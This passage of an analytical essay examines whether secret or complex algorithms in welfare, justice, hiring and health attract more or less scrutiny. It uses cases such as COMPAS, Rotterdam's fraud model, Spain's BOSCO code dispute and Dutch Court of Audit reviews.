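*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the usual refusals of access. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests and is hard to observe. Here the principal is the public, and the agent is the agency or company that makes the decisions. The paper counts private lenders and employers as agents too, because anti-discrimination law and similar rules already give them duties towards the public.

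An agency's interests diverge from the public's when it designs or buys a system. Almost every system relies on a proxy, a stand-in for what the decision ought to depend on. A crude proxy is cheaper, and the people it misjudges suffer most of the harm. Interests diverge again when somebody asks to see the system, because disclosure exposes the agency to lawsuits and embarrassment while mostly benefiting other people. An agency that chose a crude proxy to save money is unlikely to give that as its reason for refusing. It can instead cite trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system, and outsiders have trouble telling whether the concern is genuine.

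The economic case for trade secrecy is that competitors would otherwise copy an invention before its developer had recovered the investment. Cofone and Strandburg think this argument fails when a government builds its own system, since the public has already paid for it. It is also weak when an agency commissions a custom system, because the developer can include its costs in the price. It is more plausible for an off-the-shelf product. But trade secrets normally last only until a competitor reverse-engineers the product or invents it independently. Neither is likely when a single agency holds the data and the results, so the secret could last longer than it takes the developer to earn a reasonable reward.

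They also argue that people overstate technical opacity, because the decision-maker chose the model and a more understandable one often performs almost as well. Veale's interviewees included two tax agencies that had the skills to build neural networks but often chose simpler methods because they had to explain the results to colleagues. Another interviewee, a police contractor, cut the variables in a knife-crime score from 18,000 to eight, having agreed beforehand on a target accuracy of about 75%.

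Even when nobody can explain how a model reaches its outputs, its owner can disclose what it was meant to predict, what data it was trained on and how often it is wrong. These facts would have been enough to expose many bad designs. They would not explain why the model rejected a particular applicant, so technical opacity remains an obstacle to reviewing individual decisions. But an agency that won't disclose what its model was meant to predict because "nobody understands the model" is using technical opacity as an excuse for secrecy.

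### Error rates as a reason to ask for more

Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with an "error profile", the rates of different kinds of error for each social group. They use "false negative" for someone who deserved a favourable decision and did not get it, and "false positive" for someone who got one without deserving it. In fraud detection, by contrast, a false positive is usually an innocent person whom the system flags.

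An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In one example, a system with a 10% error rate is right about 97% of one group and 65% of another, which means the second group must make up about 22% of the population. Its members face more than eleven times the error rate of everyone else, but they are too few for the disparity to be obvious from the average.

The profile then determines how much more the decision-maker must disclose. If a system makes many errors of both kinds, trade secrecy and the risk of gaming are weak reasons for withholding information, because the system has little worth copying and gaming could not make it much less accurate. If the errors fall mainly on one group, or are mostly of one kind without a good reason, the decision-maker has to justify the pattern. A large imbalance may be legitimate. Wrongly refusing food aid to a hungry family is worse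 than wrongly granting it, so a good system might make many more errors of the second kind. Error rates can also differ between groups because the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another. An uneven pattern therefore justifies further questions but doesn't prove misconduct.

This is a sensible trigger because an agency can publish error rates without revealing its formula, and it works equally well for a points table and a neural network. But reliable error rates are hard to get. Calculating them requires knowing the right answer in enough cases, and fraud investigators usually know it only for people they chose to investigate, so they learn little about the cheats the system never flagged. The agency also tends to hold the data, so it may end up calculating the evidence against itself. An auditor could fix much of this by properly investigating a random sample, but that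 costs money and means investigating people nobody suspects.

### When secrecy has a point

Gaming does happen, and a tax authority that published its exact audit thresholds would presumably see a lot of returns just below them. Cofone and Strandburg set four conditions for disclosure to make gaming a serious problem:

1. the proxy is loose enough to leave room for manipulation;
2. the disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change;
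3. changing them is worth the cost;
4. the change improves the person's result without making them any more deserving of it.

They give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for ten hours of volunteering, applicants can fake their devotion in a couple of days. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, hardly anyone would do it just to get the job. The longer requirement measures devotion better and is safer to publish.

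DUO's student-grant score only partly meets the second condition. A student can't change their age and is unlikely to change course to avoid an inspection. But a student who falsely claimed to live away from home could pick a more distant address. The agency therefore had a plausible reason to conceal that it used distance from the parents' home, but much less reason to conceal the whole profile. The published British and Dutch prison models are easier cases, because a criminal record is hard to change.

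The argument that disclosure would let people game a system is usually strongest for simple systems with changeable inputs and weakest for complicated models. When a model has hundreds of interacting inputs, someone who reads the formula may still not know what to change, and changing several things at once is hard. If agencies applied the argument consistently, they would keep more of their simple rules secret, which is a concern for anyone who hopes that simple systems will be open by default.

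There is little evidence on how often gaming follows disclosure. Most of the concern among Veale's interviewees was pre-emptive, not based on experience with deployed models. The police contractor described gangs that might send nine people through a passport application to find a loophole for the tenth, a form of gaming that would not require seeing the formula. One tax agency also hid risk indicators from its own auditors, fearing that they would investigate based on the indicators instead of the model's actual output. Hiding them may protect the statistics, but it gives the officials who are supposed to check the model less information to check it with.

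Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret, gameable system is sometimes the best one available, mostly when it has moderate error rates and a better one would cost too much. They suggest showing the sensitive details to an oversight body instead of the public, which seems right for tax audits. Privacy and computer security are separate grounds for secrecy, and a system's pattern of errors doesn't show whether either is genuine.

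### Three courts and a credit check

Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not contest a score whose formula the vendor kept secret. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the inputs, which came from his record and his own answers, and that the score had not determined the sentence.

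The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports containing the score to include warnings. One warning must say that the vendor has not disclosed how it weighs the factors. This warning takes the place of the formula, much like the procedural proxies that Caputo finds in administrative law. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

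In 2017, a federal court allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due-process claim against their school district because they had no meaningful way to verify the scores it used to help decide whom to dismiss. These "value-added" scores estimate how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' test results. SAS, a software company, calculated them with proprietary software, and the district did not check them. Correcting one teacher's score meant rerunning the analysis, which could change other teachers' scores. The court did not make SAS reveal anything. It said that the remedy for an unlawful policy based on secret algorithms was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

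The Spanish case involves a much simpler system, BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. FSFE (2026), a free-software group, reports that the original scheme covered an estimated five million households, all of which had to register again by the end of 2018 under stricter rules. Those rules were in a published decree and ministerial order. The transparency foundation Civio wanted the source code to check that the program followed them.

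Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court's judgment, recounts the long dispute over the code. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but let it withhold the code as intellectual property. Two lower courts agreed, accepting that the state could own intellectual property in its software and adding security as a reason for refusal. An official from the ministry that ran BOSCO had warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and then reach databases holding people's incomes, disabilities or status as victims of gender violence. The appeal court found this conclusive, partly because Civio had not rebutted it.

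The government also argued that BOSCO was only a tool, and that anybody could still challenge the resulting decision in court. This is true, but a person who doesn't know why the program rejected them will struggle to show that it misapplied the decree. Relying on individual challenges also leaves each applicant to discover alone an error that may affect thousands. Civio had offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision, which would have let it compare that code with the law.

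In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the release of the source code. According to Civio (2025), the court held that neither security nor intellectual property is an absolute limit on what it called a constitutional right to public information. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further, arguing that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations because both determine decisions in advance. The analogy fits BOSCO especially well, because the program applied the rules on who gets the discount, and people would not accept a secret decree setting those rules.

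Complexity does not explain these outcomes. BOSCO was the simplest of the three systems, yet getting its code took about seven years. Ownership looks more important, because the private vendors in Wisconsin and Houston kept their formulas secret and the Spanish state lost. But the Spanish ministry made the same kind of argument a vendor would, and two courts accepted it. The claims also differed, since Loomis wanted a new sentence, the Houston teachers wanted fair dismissal procedures, and Civio asked for the code itself under a transparency law. An American request under a state records act might have ended differently, and so might a Spanish request for a commercial product's code.

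In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice came closer to dealing with ownership and complexity together. A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data had led to the result. A company cannot meet that duty by handing over a complicated formula. If it claims a trade secret, it cannot refuse outright but must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This is close to the staged disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend, and it applies to both simple and complex scores.

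### Rotterdam hands over its model

Between 2017 and 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports sent freedom-of-information requests for similar systems to governments across Europe and contacted dozens of cities. Only Rotterdam gave it full access to a model, after nearly two years of requests and negotiations.

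Rotterdam first released the training code, a list of variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations and an internal handbook, and later the model file. It refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns and sent charts of each variable instead. But the code behind the charts contained real rows of data, which the city had included by mistake. The rows held no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Lighthouse Reports decided to use them and delete them after publication. Without this accident, the journalists would have had to test the model mostly on invented people. The accident also shows that the city's privacy concerns were reasonable, since it leaked personal records while trying to be careful.

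The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrected for the errors of the earlier ones. Working through one score by hand could therefore take up to 4,500 questions. Hardly anyone could explain such a score, but the journalists could test it fairly easily once they had the file.

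They made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, changing nothing else. Running both copies through the model showed how much gender alone altered each person's score. They did the same for other characteristics and also compared the groups in the unaltered data. The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people with money problems or addictions. Poor Dutch also raised the score, and language is a proxy for ethnicity.

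The model was not very good at finding fraud either. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% more accurate than random selection. If checking 100 random files found 20 violations, checking 100 files chosen by the model would find about 30. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing", a somewhat harsher assessment than the city's. The "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes, so a correct prediction did not necessarily identify deliberate fraud.

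The journalists could not find out whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because the city withheld, on privacy grounds, data on which flagged people in each group had actually broken the rules. Cofone and Strandburg present the error profile as the low-risk disclosure that should come before any other, but in Rotterdam the journalists got 500 decision trees and no error profile. Summary tables would probably have posed little privacy risk, so this looks more like a practical failure than a flaw in the proposal. Still, it shows that agencies do not always disclose the lowest-risk information first. Rotterdam's code also included a script to test whether certain groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had not used it.

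Rotterdam was open about its model and became the subject of a detailed international investigation, while the cities that refused access avoided one, even if their models were worse. Lighthouse Reports notes that public bodies can be reluctant to commission public audits because they fear for their reputations, and an official elsewhere could easily have drawn the wrong lesson, that refusing access is safer. But Rotterdam had suspended the model in 2021, before it released the file, and says it did so after finding bias that it could not remove. The city's Court of Audit had also raised the risk of discrimination from variables such as language. Exposing a suspended system is less risky than exposing one still in use. Rotterdam's experience did not deter Amsterdam, which later gave the same newsroom extensive access to its own welfare-fraud model.

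Rotterdam is also a counterexample to the simplest version of the principal-agent argument, which predicts that the owner of a weak and biased model would fight hardest to hide it. The city had less to defend because it had suspended the model, and its director of income said it wanted to learn from outsiders. Without access, it is impossible to tell whether the cities that refused had better or worse models.

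### The Austrian and Flemish jobseeker models

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to sort jobseekers by their estimated chance of finding work. In 2018 the developers published a paper describing the model, a logistic regression, with the coefficients for one version. Anyone could see that being a woman lowered a person's estimated chance, and that having someone to care for lowered it further, but only for women. The AMS meant to concentrate its more expensive support on people with middling chances, so someone with a low estimate could miss out on a training place.

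The coefficients made the model easy to attack because a journalist could put the minus sign next to "female" in a headline without running any tests. The AMS replied that the numbers reflected existing disadvantages in the labour market. This is a fair description of what a regression does, but it doesn't settle whether an agency should allocate help on that basis. The data protection authority blocked the system in August 2020. A court overturned that decision in December, and in 2023 Austria's highest administrative court sent the case back for reconsideration. Even this famous example of openness was partial, because the paper had shown only one of many versions of the model.

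The Flemish employment service, VDAB, uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs include how jobseekers use the service's website. The model has no short list of coefficients to publish, and my impression, which isn't based on a count of articles or complaints, is that it has attracted much less public argument than the Austrian one.

The lack of controversy does not mean the Flemish model was fairer. Desiere and Struyven (2021) found in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Classify Jobseekers* that, at the model's highest level of accuracy, people of foreign origin who went on to find a job were 2.6 times as likely as others to have been wrongly classed as high-risk. This disparity is at least as newsworthy as a negative coefficient, but finding it required individual records and statistical analysis.

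Publishing a simple model may have drawn more criticism to Austria than to Flanders, but other differences could also explain the contrast. The Austrian service planned to restrict some jobseekers' access to training, whereas Flanders mainly used its scores to decide whom to contact first, so Austrians had more to object to. The two places also have different regulators, newspapers and politics. And Austria's model was both simpler and more open, so the comparison can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of disclosure. Disclosure alone might explain the anger, in which case a published neural network could have caused just as much.

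Choosing pairs after the outcomes are known makes this worse. People remember the Austrian model because it became a scandal, and they look for a complicated model that drew little attention to compare it with. Someone else could compare it with the published British and Dutch prison models, which are also regressions, and conclude that openness is harmless.

A better test would follow one system through a change in disclosure. The French family-benefits agency's decision to start publishing its source code may provide one. Researchers could count complaints, audits and news stories before and after. They would have to account for the agency also changing the model, and for the attention already drawn by a lawsuit over the old version.

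## Testing systems: which ones get audited

Anyone with even partial access to a system can start testing it. What they can find depends mostly on whether they have only its outputs, those outputs plus records of what later happened to the people concerned, or the whole model.

### What a tester can do with each level of access

Even an outsider with the least access can submit cases and read the results. The usual method is a paired test, in which the tester changes one detail of an application, such as the applicant's sex, and checks whether the result changes. Journalists ran a test of this kind on Rotterdam's model. Paired tests work on a neural network as well as on a points table.

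Paired tests miss quite a lot, though. A system that gives everybody the same score passes, even if the score is useless. So does a model that isn't given an applicant's sex but marks people down for part-time work, unless the tester also varies work history. A tester also can't try everything. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 2^20 sets of answers, about a million, which a computer can test, but forty allow about a trillion. A points table behaves predictably across all of them because each answer always adds the same points, whereas a complex model may give a strange result for one rare combination that the tester never tries.

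A tester can also collect real people's results and compare groups. This would detect the part-time penalty, since women more often work part-time and so would score lower on average. It would not show whether the penalty was justified, because the results don't show which applicants would have done the job well.

A tester needs outcomes, but not the formula, to calculate the error profile that Cofone and Strandburg propose. The agency must know these outcomes for more than just the people its system selected.

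A tester with full access to a points table can read the rule, but the journalists who obtained Rotterdam's model still mostly tested its outputs, though far more freely than they could have without it. Testers may also need data even when they can read the rule. DUO's student-grant score used only three factors, yet its auditors needed figures on students' migration background to establish whom it disadvantaged. Technical opacity is therefore less of an obstacle to testing a whole system than it first appears. A lack of outcome data is often a bigger obstacle, and it can affect simple systems too.

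### Researchers test what they can reach

Jack Bandy's 2021 review of algorithm audits, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 articles and found 62 audits. Search engines were the most common subject, and far fewer studies dealt with criminal justice. A later review by Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak covered only online platforms and found that researchers concentrated on Western countries and the English language.

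Search engines are secret and technically opaque, but they are also easy to test, so audits of them are not clear evidence for the attraction claim. Anyone can type a query into Google and record the results, whereas a benefits calculator usually sits behind a login and processes real people's files. Bandy also looked only for audits of public-facing systems, which leaves out most software that officials use internally. Bandy's review shows that opacity doesn't deter researchers when they can get outputs easily, but not whether they would prefer a neural network to a points table if both were equally easy to reach. Neither review divides the audited systems by complexity.

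### Ten years of argument about COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica published its test of COMPAS. Its reporters did not have the formula, but they had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. Among the people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants.

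Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a score flags 60% of future reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends, the score flags 300 reoffenders and 200 others, or 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. If 30% of the second group reoffends, it flags 180 reoffenders and 120 others, or 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend. The flag is equally reliable for both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

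People could have that argument without the formula, but the formula mattered more for another of ProPublica's findings, that Black defendants tended to get higher scores even after adjusting for factors such as age and criminal record. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that this finding came from a statistical model that ProPublica fitted to the scores, and that model may not resemble COMPAS. If COMPAS treats age in a more complicated way than the fitted model assumed, an effect of age could look like an effect of race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. That correlation still matters to the people who get the higher scores, and the objection does not apply to the error rates ProPublica reported.

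In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid predicted reoffending in the Broward data using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. They were right about 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes do equally well. These results show that a court could have had the same accuracy from a method a defendant could check, but they don't show that COMPAS itself is simple.

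Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker developed the objection to ProPublica in a 2020 paper, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They argued that the dispute had focused on whether the scores were unfair, which outsiders could not settle without the formula, and had neglected the formula's secrecy. They also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores. The low scores might have come from data errors, but it was hard to tell without the formula.

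Even the number of inputs to COMPAS is in dispute. Rudin puts it at more than 130 and worries that if clerks mistype 1% of answers, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. The vendor said in 2018 that the risk score used only six inputs and that the rest of the questionnaire served other purposes. At that error rate, and if errors are independent, about 73% of scores would rest on at least one wrong answer with 130 inputs, and about 6% with six. A published formula would have settled the dispute. Judges could also have seen from it that, as Rudin points out, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which they are supposed to take into account themselves.

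COMPAS attracted a great deal of attention, much of which went into working out what it was. Its secrecy was part of the story's appeal, but ProPublica's decision to publish its data probably mattered at least as much, because researchers could download scores, outcomes and race in one free file.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) does a similar job to COMPAS and has a published formula. No count of PSA studies exists to compare with the 81 fairness articles that used COMPAS data, but PSA data plainly never became a standard dataset in the same way. Although COMPAS, the secret score, got more papers, the PSA arguably got better tests. Evaluators have checked its predictions in several jurisdictions, often with money from the foundation behind it, and in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the score. That experiment measured the PSA's effect on real decisions,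 which another paper on the Broward data cannot do. In 2018, more than 100 civil-rights and community groups also opposed pretrial risk scores in general, including open ones.

### Kidney formulas and a sepsis alarm

Some published formulas have gone largely unchallenged for a long time. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 1999 the standard American equations included a multiplier for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. The multiplier was 1.159 in the 2009 version, so a Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got about 21. Patients in the United States generally start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant only when their result is 20 or below.

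The multiplier was published in the medical literature, and laboratories often printed two results side by side, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Some doctors and students objected, and a few hospitals dropped it. But it drew wide attention only around 2020, when *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an article by Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones, listed more than a dozen clinical tools that adjusted for race. A new equation without race followed in 2021. American transplant authorities later ordered hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients, and more than 14,000 received credit for additional time.

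The formula was public, and it had passed its developers' test because Black participants in their studies did have better measured kidney function, on average, at the same creatinine level. The neglected question was whether doctors should use race as a stand-in for whatever caused that difference, which accuracy tests can't settle. Anyone could have raised it after reading one line of arithmetic. Openness made the eventual criticism easy to write and verify, but the criticism was still slow to come.

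Epic supplies patient-record software to much of the American hospital system. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted its proprietary model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before much independent evidence on it existed. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold they examined, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures. Epic disputed the researchers' methods and later overhauled the model.

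Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, so its technique was much the same as the PSA's. Epic kept the details secret for commercial reasons, but this didn't prevent the test, because Michigan had the model's outputs and its own patients' records. Any large hospital using the software could in principle have run the same test years earlier, but presumably many assumed that Epic or another customer already had.

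The kidney formula and the sepsis model don't fit either claim well, because the people who could have checked them had little reason to think it was their job.

### The Dutch auditors

Official auditors can look beyond the systems that are easiest to download. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) describes a first survey in which ministries reported the predictive and prescriptive algorithms they considered most important. Most were relatively simple. The Court concluded that algorithms were "not a black box for us as an independent auditor", because it had been able to examine every one it identified. But it found no fully self-learning systems, so this is weak evidence about how auditors would handle very difficult models.

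The following year, the Netherlands Court of Audit audited nine systems in use at nine organisations. It chose systems with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of misuse, and deliberately included both simple and complex techniques (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Algoritmes getoetst*, 2022). A system failed if a high risk remained on any important point, such as unclear responsibilities, no check for bias, or poor control over who could change the code.

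| System | Technique | Complexity, according to the Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Simple | Passed |
| Addresses for traffic fines | Data exchange | Simple | Passed |
| Signals to councils about welfare payments | Data exchange | Simple | Passed |
| Housing benefit | Decision tree | Simple | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| State pensions | Decision tree | Simple | Failed, mainly on IT management |
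| Covid-19 support for businesses | Risk classification | Simple | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Finding earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | Simple | Failed on several points |
| Quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Complex | Failed on several points |
| Forecasting crime by place and time | Learning algorithm | Complex | Failed on several points |

Six of the nine systems failed, including both complex ones, and the three that passed were all simple. This is weak evidence that complex systems are more likely to fail, because if complexity made no difference, both would still be among the six failures 42% of the time. It is more suggestive that both were among the three systems that failed on several points, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time. But nobody chose that comparison before seeing the results, and the Court warns that its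 selection does not represent government as a whole.

Outsourcing is a plausible rival explanation. Outside parties developed and managed both the passport-photo checker and the foreign-nationals search. The Algemene Rekenkamer says the photo checker had become a black box to the agency using it because the contract had no clear agreements on the algorithm, so the agency could not verify that it still worked. Such a contract would make a lookup table as opaque to the agency as a neural network. The search function was technically simple, yet the ministry had lost track of its risks in much the same way.

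The contrast was sharper for privacy assessments. The Algemene Rekenkamer found assessments for all seven simple systems, or for the processes they belonged to, but for neither of the two complex systems. If the two missing assessments had been distributed at random among the nine systems, the chance of both falling on the complex ones would have been 1 in 36. If opacity reliably made organisations more careful, the complex systems should have been the first to be assessed.

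The police system complicates this, because Dutch police fall under a separate privacy law. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the Dutch lower house, the responsible minister complained that the Court had tested the police against the GDPR and that nobody could predict what a test against the right law would have shown. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026) found that the police had also skipped a legally required privacy assessment for iTrechter, which searches sensor data, such as number plates read by roadside cameras, for suspicious patterns. Police staff build and revise those patterns with the team that uses them. The police may just be bad at these assessments, whatever technique a system uses.

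A pass or a fail is also weak evidence of whether a system treats people correctly, because the Court mostly examined controls, such as whether anyone had checked for bias, and did not run bias tests of its own. According to another answer to the Tweede Kamer, the Court could not conclude, without looking deeper into the algorithm, whether the selection criteria for the crime forecasts had been discriminatory. The minister responded by asking the police to tighten their procedures for recording checks. The Court's approach closely resembles the procedural review that Caputo describes in American courts, but the Court used the same framework for every system, including those, such as decision trees, that it could have read line by line.

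Only four of the nine systems could decide cases even partly by themselves, and all four were technically simple. They dealt with housing benefit, pensions, business support and fitness to drive. A year earlier, the Netherlands Court of Audit had concluded from the ministries' reports that ministries automated decisions only in simple administrative tasks that did not affect private citizens. Pension decisions do affect private citizens, so the ministries had evidently left some of the most important simple systems off their lists.

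### What the follow-up audits chose

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the state secretary for digitisation took immediate action, but that the responses of the police and the migration service were "particularly worrying". A later state secretary, Szabó (2025), told parliament in February that the Court was examining three algorithms in that year's audit, as in previous years. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems, which would take about 144 years to audit at three a year. The same survey found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems and had an incentive to classify them as low risk.

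Few systems get audited, so how they are chosen matters a great deal. In 2025 the Court chose only risk models, which select people or businesses for extra checks or help, because the public was concerned about them. In a sense the models did attract oversight, but the concern was about what they are used for rather than their opacity. Some of it came from the DUO affair, where the rule at fault used only three factors.

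One of the three was a model that UWV, the employee-insurance agency, uses to find people who may be ineligible for unemployment benefit because they lost their jobs through their own fault. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW* reports that UWV controlled by far the most of the 55 risks the audit checked. UWV had justified every variable in the model. But it had gaps in IT management, did not actively tell applicants how it processed their data, and had not yet tested for indirect discrimination by race or nationality, though it had begun a pilot to work out how to do so.

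UWV also solves the problem of missing outcomes. The model selects 70% of the files that caseworkers investigate and the other 30% are drawn at random, without caseworkers knowing which are which. They found culpable unemployment in 17% of the model's files and 5.5% of the random ones, so the model was about three times as good as chance, compared with one and a half times for Rotterdam's. Because the random files include people the model would not have selected, UWV can also estimate whom the model misses. The method doesn't require understanding the model, and any agency could use it for a points table.

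With iTrechter, by contrast, the police could not say how many alerts officers had followed up or how many of those had led to anything. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found most of the system's 48 risks wholly or partly under control. For example, a prosecutor must approve each profile beforehand, and no profile may run for more than a year. But without data on outcomes, neither the police nor the Court can tell whether the system works. Other official bodies test systems too. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

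### Inside two benefit agencies

An agency decides how thoroughly to check its own systems long before an outside auditor arrives. In late 2024, two Dutch social-security agencies let a researcher read internal documents and interview 31 people, on condition that the agencies stayed anonymous. Both select benefit recipients for investigation under the same law, but one uses only rule-based selection, while the other also uses trained models. This makes them closer to a controlled comparison than most pairs in this field.

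At the second agency, trained models get more checks than database searches or rules. One-off searches for people who match a profile and rules that staff run repeatedly both get a privacy assessment. A trained model gets a longer privacy assessment involving more people, including outside consultants, and then a separate assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, to which clients and interest groups contribute. The agency's policy on models requires the fundamental rights assessment. The policy doesn't cover recurring rules because they don't meet its definition of a model, though an analyst there said that such a rule could take quite a few lines of code.

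The first agency had also written its algorithm policy mainly with trained models in mind. Its managers had realised only recently, as simpler risk profiles attracted attention, that the policy ought to cover those too, and they had not yet worked out how. The agency had introduced an ethical assessment for its rule-based profiles, which includes a bias check on nationality, foreign birth, age and gender, and had completed one such assessment.

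This is good evidence that opacity attracts oversight inside organisations, though the trained models also process thousands of people every month, so scale may explain part of the extra care. More checking also isn't always better. Staff at the second agency found the rights assessment slow and repetitive, and there were so many assessments that its data-protection officer struggled to track whether anyone carried out the promised safeguards.

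The first agency paused development of its own trained model, citing public attention to AI and the coming AI Act. Scrutiny of complex systems had pushed it towards simple rules, which its policy did not yet clearly cover.

### New York leaves it to employers

New York City instead made employers commission the audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

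The required test needs only the tool's outputs. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the rate for the group with the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the people selected performed well, so a tool that chose candidates at random would produce ratios close to 1.

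The city's rules cover only tools in which a computer at least partly works out which inputs matter and how much, so a scoring sheet whose weights a manager chose is exempt. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city interprets narrowly to mean that the output is the only factor, counts for more than any other, or overrides conclusions from other evidence. An employer that uses a very opaque model but tells recruiters to treat its score as one consideration among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, without getting approval or telling anyone.

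In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators looked for the audits of 391 employers. They found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates. The researchers called the absence of a posted audit "null compliance" because the employer might be breaking the law, might have concluded that its tool was exempt, or might not use such a tool, and an outsider can't tell which. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that nobody has a way to verify what employers do disclose.

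New York City's consumer and worker protection department is supposed to enforce the city's AI hiring law. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that the staff called the city's helpline 12 times with complaints or questions about the law, and only three calls reached the right place.

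The auditors only had to read what companies had put on their websites, so better technical skills would not have closed most of the gap between one problem and 17. The department had received just two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't complain about it. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including more reviews on its own initiative. These changes will help with employers that publish a poor audit, but to catch employers that decide the law doesn't cover them and disclose nothing, the city would have to ask what software they use.

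## Reviewing single decisions: whether people check opaque systems harder

New York exempts hiring tools whose score is only one of several considerations. This exemption is reasonable only if recruiters actually weigh the score against everything else. Many other rules make the same assumption about caseworkers, clinicians and judges. These reviewers compare a system's output with what they know about the person, then approve or override it. Auditors examine a handful of systems a year, whereas reviewers can in principle check every decision.

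Opacity could make people check a decision more closely or less closely. A caseworker who can't see how a score was produced may distrust it and read the file more carefully, or may see no reasoning to dispute and approve it.

### Telling automation bias from algorithm aversion

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong output or to miss a problem because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a reviewer rejects good advice.

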